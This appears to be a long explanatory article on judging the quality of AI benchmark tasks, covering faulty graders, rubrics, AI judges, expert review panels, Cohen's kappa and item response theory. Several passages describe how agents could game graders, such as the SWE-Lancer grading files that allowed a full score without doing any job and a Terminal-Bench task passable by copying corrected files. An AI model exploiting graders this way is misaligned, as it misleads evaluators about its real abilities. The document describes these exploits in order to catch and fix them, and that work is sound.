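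How much a grader should check depends on what the buyer means by success. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions for the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The rejection rate also differs from the false-pass rate in the formula, because a maintainer may reject code that works.

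### End states and short answers

When an agent changes a booking or edits a website, the grader can compare the result with the correct one. This works badly when the correct result is no change, as in the τ-bench airline tasks that an agent should refuse. The grader for these tasks only checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passes 35%. A better grader would also check that the agent had looked up the booking and told the customer why it could not help.

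Zhu and colleagues found such faults with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions about whether a task requires the intended ability, whether the grader recognises success, and whether the published report admits the weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks, and seven had graders that could misjudge the outcome. Among the false passes were these:

- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers it fed to the code but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. This overstated the share of correct code by 31 percentage points.
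- WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, ignored irrelevant extra material in a reply, and its AI judge accepted an empty reply to questions that had no answer. Scores were up to 5.2% too high.
- CVE-Bench, a security test, looked for signs that an agent had attempted one type of attack, without checking that it had worked. Scores were 32.5% too high until its makers changed the check.
- SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, gave agents enough access to the grading files that one could score 100% without completing any job.

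An agent can deliberately exploit the last of these. In general, the system under test should not be able to read or change the grader, the expected results, or anything else the grader relies on.

An end-state check can also give wrong results if it runs at the wrong time. τ-bench determines the correct end state by running the reference solution in the same database the agent used, and it doesn't undo the changes afterwards. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own scoring program, which reads the agent's result first. But Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used a separate program to score 4,320 conversations after they had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result. The measured success rate was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' actions in a clean database. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points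 and changed which agent ranked first.

Programs that match answers against a key make assumptions about how people write. Those assumptions caused the false fails in the earlier examples of "1, 2, and 4" and kilojoules per mole. A grader that searches a reply for the key can also wrongly accept "the fee is not refundable" when the key is "refundable", or a reply that names every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend stating the required format in the instructions, allowing for equivalent wording, and testing the grader on negations and lists. They consider it fair to fail a response that ignores a format the instructions clearly required.

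### Rubrics and AI judges

Work such as a tax memo can't be graded by checking an end state or matching a short answer, so the task's author usually writes a rubric. If the work must meet every criterion, each added criterion makes it more likely that a grading error will fail good work. Suppose a good memo meets all ten criteria, and the grader marks each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the memo needs all ten marks to pass, it will pass only 60% of the time. If it needs eight, it will pass 99% of the time, but so will many memos that miss one or two criteria, perhaps including the deadline that could cost the client a large sum. It's usually better to make the essential criteria compulsory and add up points for the rest.

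A model often does the grading, and it may not be capable enough to do it well. Omni-MATH came with its own AI judge, Omni-Judge, which compares a model's final answer with the reference answer. Ballon and colleagues graded five models on the 4,181 cleaned problems with Omni-Judge and again with GPT-5 mini. As described earlier, two mathematicians examined 100 disagreements between these judges over GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements where the problem itself was not faulty.

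The grader's main weakness was recognising equivalent answers. In one case, it rejected a fraction that differed from the reference only in how far it was simplified. In another, the reference answer was a long sum, and GPT-5 had worked out a short formula for it. The mathematicians needed help from several AI models to confirm that the two were equal.

The 96.4% applies only to the disagreements. If the 100 are typical of all 338, Omni-Judge misjudged about 280 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 7%, not counting any mistakes that both judges made. GPT-5's overall score was nearly the same with either judge, so the disagreements in each direction must have roughly balanced. They didn't balance for other models. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the grading, and on the hardest problems the two judges' scores for the same model differed by as much as 12 points.

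A capable judge can still reject a correct answer because it follows instructions. One reference answer listed four pairs of numbers that satisfy an equation but omitted others, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 gave a general rule that covers all the pairs. Omni-Judge accepted this answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the reference as correct. Neither judge could properly grade tasks that didn't suit a short reference answer. For example, an estimate that deserved 18.44 out of 20 points under the problem's own scoring rule was marked incorrect.

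Some vendors use AI to make software tests more flexible. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) has an agent follow experts' instructions to write tests that suit each submitted solution. This avoids penalising a solution for its choice of names. But different systems then get somewhat different tests, and the buyer has to check the agent's judgment as well as the tests.

### Putting the grader through a trial

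A buyer can find many of these faults by giving the grader work whose quality is already known. Five submissions per task cover the main possibilities. For the refund task, they might be:

| Submission | In the refund task | Expected result | What an unexpected result suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference solution | The author's own change | Pass | The grader or its environment is broken |
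| Different correct solution | Code by a second engineer who has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution | Pass | The tests require something the instructions leave open |
| Partial solution | Refunds the room but not the breakfast that the guest paid for in advance | Fail | The tests cover only part of the job |
| Empty solution | The untouched code | Fail | The grader gives credit for no work |
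| Plausible wrong solution | Counts the 24 hours back from arrival, when the ticket counts them from booking | Fail | No test uses a booking for which the two readings differ |

The buyer should write down the expected score for each submission before running anything. Otherwise, if the second engineer's code fails, the buyer may be tempted to decide that it wasn't correct. If the task gives partial marks, the expected score for the partial solution should be a number or a narrow range. The buyer should run each submission a few times in a clean environment, as in the earlier check of the reference solution.

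The vendor in the example ran the grader on only the reference solution and the untouched code, so it missed the unstated rule about commissions. Grading the second engineer's code would expose that rule. A tester who has already tried the task, as in METR's trial run, can supply this kind of independent solution without extra work.

An alternative solution used to test the grader should differ substantially from the reference solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct repairs in which 45 did not match the developer's code, and some changed other parts of the program altogether. One alternative is often not enough. If a test rejects half of all correct solutions, three independent alternatives have a seven in eight chance of exposing the problem. If it rejects one in five, the buyer needs 14 for a 95% chance.

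Failed attempts by AI systems are an easy source of more alternative solutions. The ones to read first fail the tests for the new feature but break nothing else. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, 90% of failed solutions to the flagged tasks fit this pattern, compared with 51% for tasks that neither judge flagged.

Wrong solutions are easier to produce. The buyer can delete part of the reference solution, or ask a model to introduce a subtle mistake, as Yu and colleagues did. Some of these changes don't affect what the program does, so Yu and colleagues had three models vote on whether each altered version was wrong. An expert should check at least the versions that the grader accepts.

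When a grader consists of many small tests, it helps to check each one separately. ProgramBench asks agents to rebuild a program they can run but whose code they can't read. Its makers kept a test only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. Tests that check for damage to existing functions are an exception to the second requirement, since they should pass on untouched code.

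For answer matching, the five submissions can be short: the key itself, the same answer in another form, an incomplete answer, a blank, and a near miss. The near miss needs particular care when the answer is a number. Chen planted 21 faults in each of three graders to test a set of automatic checks. The checks caught 56 of the 63 faults, but none detected a grader that was too lenient about numbers. If the tolerance is 1%, the buyer should submit an answer that is off by 2%.

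An AI judge needs a larger trial, because it can be right about five responses and wrong about the sixth. The buyer can collect, say, 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses to tasks of the same kind, have experts confirm which are which, and count the judge's errors. The share of correct responses it rejects estimates *b*, and the share of incorrect ones it accepts estimates *a*. If the estimate of *b* is 20%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. The responses should come from several systems and include answers to hard tasks, where judges do worse.

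When a correct solution fails, the buyer can add the missing requirement to the instructions if it matters, or loosen the test if it doesn't. The hotel wants the commission cancelled, so that rule belongs in the ticket. The test that requires a function to be called `get_annotation` can be loosened, because nobody needs that name. After either change, the buyer should run the grader on all five submissions again. When Aggarwal and Hu's model loosened one test for pylint, the new version accepted any full file path containing "pylint", including wrong ones.

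## Who should review the tasks, and how?

Most of the checks so far depend on someone's judgment about whether an unwritten rule is common knowledge in the field, whether a second answer is also right, or whether a solution that the grader rejected solves the task. One reviewer will get some of these decisions wrong, and adding reviewers doesn't always fix that. Three people reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, and many faulty tasks still got through.

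### How a review panel works

Exam writers ask panels of subject experts to review new questions. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish, tells test developers to report how they chose their experts, what training the experts received, whether they judged independently, and how far they agreed. A buyer of evaluation tasks can run a panel along the same lines:

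1. The buyer lists the subjects that the tasks cover and recruits at least two reviewers for each. The refund task needs someone who can read the code and someone who knows how hotels handle bookings. None of them should work for the vendor, and their pay should not depend on their verdicts.
2. The reviewers study a written rubric and practise on a few tasks whose faults the buyer already knows. If they miss most of the faults, the rubric or the choice of reviewers needs to change before the real work starts.
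3. Each reviewer rates the tasks alone. If reviewers talk first, the most confident one can bring the others round, and the buyer can't tell five judgments from one.
4. For every verdict, the reviewer records a reason that someone else can check, such as a line in the ticket, a calculation or a published source.
5. The reviewers discuss the tasks on which they disagree. If they still disagree, an adjudicator who did not rate the task decides. The buyer keeps the original ratings.

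At least one reviewer should be competent in the general field but new to the author's specialty, because a reviewer with the same background may miss the same problems. For example, a second engineer from the hotel business may share the author's blind spot about commissions.

Real panels are often looser than this. Beck (2020), in *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests*, examined 72 reports on how such tests were developed. Outside experts took part in 56 of the projects, but ten of the reports on those projects did not make clear what the experts did. None of them adequately explained how the developers decided what the experts should contribute. So a vendor who writes "reviewed by experts" tells the buyer very little, even by the standards of published research.

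### Facts and opinions

Beck separates three kinds of question that test developers put to experts. Some have an answer that anyone can check. Some have a true answer that nobody has yet found out. The rest ask for an opinion. The distinction matters when reviewers disagree, because a vote can summarise opinions but can't settle a fact. Applied to evaluation tasks, it gives a rubric like this:

| Question for the reviewer | Kind of answer | If reviewers disagree |
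| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the grader check anything that a solver can't learn from the task? | Fact | Search the instructions and files for the rule |
| Is the recorded answer right? | Fact | Have another expert solve the task blind |
| Does the grader reject a correct approach? | Fact | Write that solution and run the grader on it |
| How often does this work come up in the job? | Fact that perhaps nobody knows | Collect data or drop the question |
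| Is this work essential to the job? | Opinion | Count the votes |

Beck also warns against asking experts whether test takers will understand a question, since the experts can only speculate. A trial run is a better way to find out. Beck distrusts average ratings as well, though many developers calculate them. If four reviewers rate a task 5 out of 5 for correctness and the fifth rates it 1 because the answer key has the wrong sign, the task still averages 4.2.

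For the last row of the table, the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a measure in 1975, the *content validity ratio*. Each panellist says whether an item is essential to the ability that the test should measure. If *n* of *N* panellists say yes, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

If 8 of 10 panellists call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. The ratio is 1 if every panellist calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and negative if fewer than half do.

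The same ratio is weaker evidence when the panel is small. Four yes votes out of five give a ratio of 0.6, as do eight out of ten. If panellists voted by tossing coins, at least four out of five would vote yes 19% of the time, while at least eight out of ten would do so 5.5% of the time. A buyer with only five panellists should probably insist that all five vote yes.

A high ratio is evidence only that the work belongs in the test, because ten hotel managers could all agree that refunds are essential without opening the code.

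### Agreement when defects are rare

Buyers often want to know whether two reviewers apply the rubric in the same way. The obvious measure, the share of tasks on which they agree, is misleading when most tasks are sound. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 tasks and each call five of them defective:

| | Second reviewer: defective | Second reviewer: sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
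| First reviewer: defective | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| First reviewer: sound | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 tasks, which sounds excellent. But they agree about only one defect, and two people who each picked five tasks at random would agree almost as often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both reviewers would say "defective" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of tasks and "sound" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. If each reviewer had called half of the tasks defective and they had still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84.

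Two good reviewers can have a low kappa. One may be good at spotting wrong keys and the other at spotting missing files, and all nine tasks they flagged could be faulty. The buyer should investigate all nine, then check the recorded reasons to see whether the reviewers read the rubric differently. A high kappa shows only that the reviewers are consistent with each other. If both follow the author's solution and find it convincing, they will both accept a wrong key.

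People can reach a high kappa on a clear question. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, human reviewers judged whether the task or the AI agent was to blame for failures on a software engineering test, and their kappa was 0.93. That is probably easier than judging whether a task has a fault that nobody has run into yet.

### Rules for writing questions

Educators have also written down what makes a multiple-choice question bad. One widely used list, from a 2006 study of nursing exams, has 19 rules. Some require the question to state one focused problem in unambiguous words. Others prevent giveaways, such as a correct option that is longer than the rest or the only one that fits the grammar. The list also calls for exactly one best answer, plausible wrong options, and numerical options listed in order.

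*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied these rules to 12 multiple-choice tests for AI systems. An AI judge checked each question against each rule, using a definition and six examples. Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more of the rules. By that standard, the judge found more than 90% of the questions unacceptable in seven of the 12 tests. Questions from student exams broke fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or AI models.

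These percentages are rough, because the judges were only fairly reliable. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.53 with a human annotator on questions from AI tests, and 0.33 on questions from student exams. The rules also differ greatly in importance. Numbers out of order will hardly affect an AI system, but a second correct answer can make its score wrong. Still, the ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested correctly answered 75% of the questions with two or more flaws, compared with 83% of the others. Removing the flawed questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, a larger change than removing the same number at random produced. Some of the flawed questions may have been harder, so bad writing may not explain the whole eight-point gap.

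Some rules for writing test questions don't apply to every task. The word "always" is suspect in most multiple-choice options but may be exactly right in a mathematical one, and an underscore in code is not a blank to fill in. For agent tasks, the rules about clear wording and a complete statement of the problem still apply well. The rule against irrelevant text does not, because picking out what matters from a messy folder may be part of what the buyer wants to test.

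Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, reviewed 14 studies of automated checks for such flaws, and they warn about how developers report accuracy. One tool, SAQUET, which Moore helped to build, checked 271 questions against the 19 rules. Of its 5,149 decisions, 94.13% matched the experts'. But the experts had found only 356 violations, so a program that never reported a flaw would have been right 93.09% of the time. In Balepur and colleagues' results, Gemma-3 27B came close to being such a program, with an accuracy of 93% and a kappa of 0.02 on the student exams.

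Detection also varies with the kind of flaw. In a dental study in the review, GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws that experts had identified. It found all seven duplicate questions, but only one of the 23 off-topic questions and one of the six with a wrong or missing answer. So a buyer whose vendor advertises a checker with 94% accuracy should ask what share of each kind of flaw it finds and what share of its flags are right.

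Fixing flaws automatically is harder still. Balepur and colleagues asked three AI models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and told them which rules each question broke. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a flaw that the original did not. An earlier revision of MMLU also introduced flaws when its makers had AI models write extra wrong options to make the test harder. For a question about how an element's atomic number changes, where the answer key is "zero", a model added "does not change" as a wrong option, although it means the same thing.

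A repaired task can also read well but no longer test the intended content. In another study that Moore and Diana describe, software revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the results flawless, but only 14 still covered the intended content. The panel therefore has to review tasks again after repair, and the people who repaired them should not judge the results. When one team used ChatGPT to revise health-science questions, its own raters preferred the new versions, but ten outside evaluators saw no significant difference overall.

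### How HLE-Verified reviewed a whole exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough published example of review and repair. It rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, judging the problem, the final answer and the question author's rationale separately. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested on the exam.

In the first stage, reviewers looked for questions that were usable without changes. Outside experts in each subject marked the three parts as valid or not and wrote short notes. AI models attempted each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted a question only if the problem and the answer were both valid and nothing looked seriously ambiguous. They treated the models' results as a reason to recheck a question,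 not as proof that it was valid or invalid.

In the second stage, two independent teams of experts from outside suppliers each proposed a repair for every question that seemed fixable. They corrected the problem first, then the solution, then the answer, and noted each change. They had to keep what the question was meant to test, and if they couldn't, they marked the question as beyond repair. AI models generated further repairs, and in-house experts chose one version or combined several, changing as little as possible.

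Comparing two independent proposals also tests the repair, much as re-solving a task blind tests its answer key. If the teams make different assumptions and get different answers, the question is probably still ambiguous.

The first stage confirmed 668 questions. The second repaired 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. Together, the repaired and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but not all of them had errors that affect scores, because many of the repairs corrected only the rationale. Zhai and colleagues also report how much models' scores rose on the whole exam and on the questions whose problem or answer had changed. The ratio of the two increases implies that such changes affected about a quarter of the questions without images.

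The outside experts could see the answer and rationale when they judged each question, so in the first stage only the models solved the questions without the key. Because reviewers tend to approve a key they can see, some of the 668 confirmed questions may still be wrong, particularly where the models couldn't solve them and the experts had only the author's reasoning to go on.

### What an "uncertain" verdict is for

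Zhai and colleagues labelled a question uncertain when deciding it would have required making an unusual assumption, consulting an authoritative source they did not have, using knowledge outside the team's expertise, or resolving a dispute between experts. Each of these 689 questions has a note giving the reason and the kind of specialist who could settle it.

The "uncertain" label depends as much on the panel as on the questions. Repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among the questions that the first stage had not confirmed, reviewers judged more than 92% of the problem statements valid in mathematics and in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering, the humanities and a mixed group of other subjects, they judged only 22–30% valid, but they marked most of the others uncertain rather than wrong. A panel with more engineers might have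 confirmed many of them.

If reviewers can answer only "sound" or "defective", they can't record this information. Cautious reviewers will reject tasks that are fine, generous ones will pass tasks that nobody has really checked, and all the verdicts will look equally certain to the buyer. Similarly, Moore and Diana recommend allowing "uncertain" and "not applicable" because a forced choice can make a legitimate design decision look like a flaw.

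The buyer can also work out how much the uncertain tasks affect the score. Suppose a test has 70 confirmed tasks and 30 uncertain ones, and a system passes 56 of the confirmed tasks and 9 of the uncertain ones. It scores 80% on the confirmed tasks and 65% on all 100. The 80% is nearer the truth if the uncertain tasks are mostly faulty, while the 65% is nearer if they are just difficult. A gap of 15 points would justify paying a specialist to look at the 30 tasks, but a gap of one point might not.

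Zhai and colleagues argue that including a bad question is worse than leaving out a good one, because an omission only makes the test shorter. That is true if the omitted questions are a random selection, but theirs were concentrated in certain subjects. A buyer who used only the confirmed and repaired questions would therefore also get a test with less engineering and humanities.

Reviewers may use "uncertain" to avoid hard decisions. Asking them for a reason each time helps, because each reason calls for a different action. The buyer can add an unusual assumption to the instructions, look up a missing source, or hire someone with the expertise a reviewer lacks. If qualified experts have seen the same evidence and still disagree, the buyer should usually drop the task, because neither answer would show that the system made a mistake.

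### AI models as reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap enough for a buyer to use one on every task. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models check 50 bioinformatics tasks in under 12 minutes and for less than $15 in total. Each model read a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment together and looked for mismatches between them.

When a model reviews tasks, its measured detection rate depends on what counts as finding a defect. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench (2026), which uses faults that test makers acknowledged when they released corrected versions. The model reviews the uncorrected task, and a detection counts only if it identifies the right cause. An agent based on GPT-5.4 found 35% to 60% of the faults in sets of tasks from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Counting every flag on a faulty task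 as a detection would have overstated the rate by up to 54 percentage points.

The stricter count is the useful one because a model can flag a defective task without identifying the defect. A model that flagged every task would catch all the defective ones. Similarly, a model might flag the refund ticket because its last sentence, "Later cancellations should work as they do now", is vague. If the vendor rewrites that sentence, the commission rule will still be missing.

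Several models together find more problems than a single model does. Human experts had already revised 17 of the 50 bioinformatics tasks, and Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 separate issues. The best single model identified 13 of these exactly, and all five models together identified 20. But the five produced 383 findings in total, including repeats, so somebody had to sort them. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to go through the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions. They found five further problems that looked real, along with many that were minor or matters of scientific judgment.

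Models can find faults that experts have missed. In one of these tasks, the reference program discards two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models noticed, but the experts who had re-reviewed the task did not, perhaps because they could see a good scientific reason for leaving the samples out. In another test, the instructions specified one data file to analyse, but the reference solution used a different one. Human reviewers had missed this mistake through several rounds of review.

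An independent audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found similar problems, even though the test's makers had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had set an AI agent to look for ways to cheat. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It gave 15 of the 89 tasks a 3 or lower. The blogger read all 15 and judged that ten had real problems and two were false alarms, but lacked the expertise to decide on the other three.

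In the lowest-rated task, the agent has to recover lost changes to a website from the project's Git history and merge them. The agent could also read a folder containing the corrected files, and the tests checked only the contents of the final files, so an agent could pass by copying the corrected files. In another task, the reference solution broke the instructions by accepting certain malformed internet addresses, and no test covered the case.

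The blogger had asked only about test coverage, which partly explains why Buchanan and colleagues later found many more faulty tasks in the same test. A buyer should ask an AI reviewer about each kind of fault separately.

### From suspicion to proof

An expert has to read an AI reviewer's written objection and decide whether to believe it. A solution that makes the grader fail is much quicker to judge. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent reports suspected faults in a grader and a second tries to refute them. Where possible, the system turns each surviving objection into a solution and runs it through the real grader.

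On 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, this check confirmed that 27 graders accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of 66 graders accepted a corrupted result. On DeepSWE, a programming test, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of its changes removed. A programmer still has to confirm that the missing block mattered, but that takes minutes, and the vendor can't dismiss the finding as a matter of opinion.

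AI reviewers are worst at finding faults that appear only when a task runs. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* concludes that they can save people much of the work on faults in the text, but that faults in the infrastructure still need human expertise. Letting the reviewer run the task does not always help. When GPT-5.4 could run the task, it tended to attribute failures caused by the task to its own code. Gemini was less prone to this.

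Reviewers can find more faults when they have records of earlier attempts as well as the task files. When Wang and colleagues gave their AI auditor both, the share of tasks in which it found major faults rose by 8.5 percentage points, on average across eight tests. Nearly half of the major faults it found with the records had not counted as major when it read the files alone. *Verifying the Verifiers* also found that the best AI reviewer was one that could run code and tests. Its agreement with the human reviewers about whether the task or the agent was to blame had a kappa of about 0.83.

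The evidence suggests dividing the work roughly as follows:

| Fault | What an AI reviewer can do | What a person has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, reference solution and grader don't match | Find many of these by comparing the files | Decide which of them is right |
| Duplicate questions or broken format rules | Find nearly all | Check a few |
| Grader accepts incomplete work | Write a solution that exposes the fault | Confirm that the solution is incomplete |
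| Software, network or time limits fail | Find some, mostly from records of attempts | Run the task in its real environment |
| Convention that only specialists know | Notice that it is missing from the text | Decide whether a competent solver would know it |
| Work that isn't part of the job | Give an opinion of unknown value | Vote as a panel |

The third row needs some caution. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named weak tests as the main fault more than twice as often as the AI agents did. Unless an agent is told to build a wrong solution, it may not notice that one would pass the tests.

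Only one of the 24 bioinformatics issues was missed entirely by all five models, and it also involved a specialist convention. The question used the term "frequency ratio", which can be defined in more than one way, and there was no contradiction between two files for the models to find.

Panellists should record their own ratings before they see the AI findings, because otherwise they may concentrate on the flagged tasks and check the others less carefully. They should still review the unflagged tasks, since a single model misses around half of the known faults. For the refund task, a model that compares the ninth test with the ticket has a good chance of reporting that the commission appears only in the test. If the vendor replies that every hotel engineer knows about commissions, the buyer will need to ask a hotel engineer whether that is true.

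## Do the tasks separate stronger systems from weaker ones?

Reviewers find some faults by reading a task, and a buyer can find others by running all the delivered tasks on a range of AI models and seeing which models solved which tasks. Exam writers call this method *item analysis*. It starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, in which 1 means success and 0 means failure. The table also shows how well each task separates stronger models from weaker ones.

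### A matrix with eight models

Suppose the institute that ordered the refund task tries its delivery on eight models. Each model has a *rest score* for each task, which is the percentage of the other tasks that it solved. (Rest scores differ slightly from task to task, but the table ignores this.)

| Model | Rest score | Task A, sound | Task B, wrong key | Task C, very hard | Refund task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
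| 1 | 90 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 85 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficulty | | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Upper-lower index | | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correlation with rest score | | 0.87 | −0.74 | 0.50 | Undefined |

*Difficulty* is the share of models that solve the task, so confusingly a higher number means an easier task.

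The *upper-lower index* is the success rate in the stronger half of the models minus the success rate in the weaker half. One of the four stronger models passes Task B and three of the four weaker ones do, so the index is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With large groups, exam writers often compare the top and bottom 27% instead.

The index ignores differences within each half. The *point-biserial correlation* uses the rest scores themselves:

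*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *M*₁ is the average rest score of the models that pass the task, *M*₀ is the average for those that fail, *s* is the standard deviation of all the rest scores, and *p* is the difficulty. For Task A, the averages are 76 and 38.3 and the standard deviation is 21.1, which gives 0.87. For Task B, the averages are 46.25 and 77.5, which gives −0.74.

The formula uses the rest score instead of the total because the total includes the task itself, and every task correlates with itself. On a test of ten unrelated tasks with the same spread of results, each task would still have a correlation of about 0.32 with the total.

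Task B is a multiple-choice question with a wrong answer key. The strongest models pick the right option and are marked wrong, while weaker models spread their answers across the options and sometimes match the key. A wrong key wouldn't produce this pattern if the answer were an eight-digit number, because no model would match it by chance and every model would score zero. Every model does score zero on the refund task, and those scores can't show whether the task is missing a commission rule or is merely too hard.

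Task C shows why a buyer should compare correlations only between tasks of similar difficulty. Its one success came from the strongest model, which is the best ordering a single success can give, yet its correlation is only 0.50. If that one success had instead been a lucky guess by the weakest model, the correlation would have been −0.57.

Real questions show the same range. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines 567 MMLU questions that 66 models had answered. One question had a correlation of 0.84 with the rest of the test, and success on it rose steadily from the weakest group of models to the strongest. Two others had correlations near or below zero. The average correlation was −0.02 for the 144 questions that fewer than a fifth of the models got right, compared with 0.42 for questions of medium difficulty. Lucky guesses and wrong answer keys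 would both produce that pattern, so it makes sense to start checking a multiple-choice delivery with its hardest questions.

### Curves for ability and difficulty

The share of models that solve a task depends on which models the buyer happened to try. *Item response theory* deals with this by estimating the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, on one scale. In its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, the probability that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* is

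1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. A model one unit above it has a 73% chance, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. (Difficulty now runs the natural way, with higher numbers for harder tasks.)

The *two-parameter model* multiplies (*θ* − *b*) by a discrimination parameter, *a*, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The table shows four tasks with a difficulty of 0.

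| Discrimination | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 (same as Rasch) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| −1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The Rasch model assumes that every task's curve is equally steep, but the curves of real tasks differ. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted these curves to the results of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The data contradicted equal steepness on all eight, and discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each.

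A task separates models best when their ability is close to its difficulty. The information it gives about a model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the task's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of solving it. If *a* is 2, this is 1.0 for a model with a 50% chance and 0.19 for a model with a 95% chance. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a paper on testing models with logical proofs, recommends a Wright map, a chart that puts models and tasks on the same scale. A buyer can use it to check whether any tasks lie near the strongest models.

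A hard test can still have too few tasks that separate the strongest systems from each other. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed the answers of 29 models to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The questions measured moderate ability well, but precision dropped sharply among the strongest models. Engineering questions were the hardest of any subject but the least effective at separating stronger models from weaker ones, with a median discrimination of 0.77, compared with 2.63 for computer science.

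These curves need more test takers than most buyers have. If a task splits the models perfectly, as Task A does, a steeper curve always fits better and the estimate of *a* grows without limit. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the estimate exceeded the limit of 5 for between 14% and 26% of the questions, depending on the starting values given to the software. Even 192 models were not enough for a plain fit. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of the models to pick the 25 most discriminating questions on one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding an assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised this to 68%. With a dozen models, a buyer should use the correlation with the rest score instead.

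### Searching nine benchmarks for faults

Reporting a test result as one average score assumes something about the questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses that assumption to find bad questions.

1. Suppose the total score contains all the information that the test gives about a model's ability, so that it makes no difference which questions the model got right. Suppose also that, among models of equal ability, success on one question is unrelated to success on another.
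2. It follows that one ability underlies all the answers, and that every question has a Rasch curve. The chance of success on each question therefore rises with ability.
3. If the chances of success on two questions both rise with ability, results on the two can't be negatively correlated across models. Nor can results on a question and the total score.
4. A question with clearly negative correlations therefore contradicts the assumptions, and an expert should read it.

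Step 3 works for any rising curves, so the argument doesn't depend on the Rasch model's stricter assumption that all curves are equally steep. The method therefore still works when questions differ in steepness, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that real ones do.

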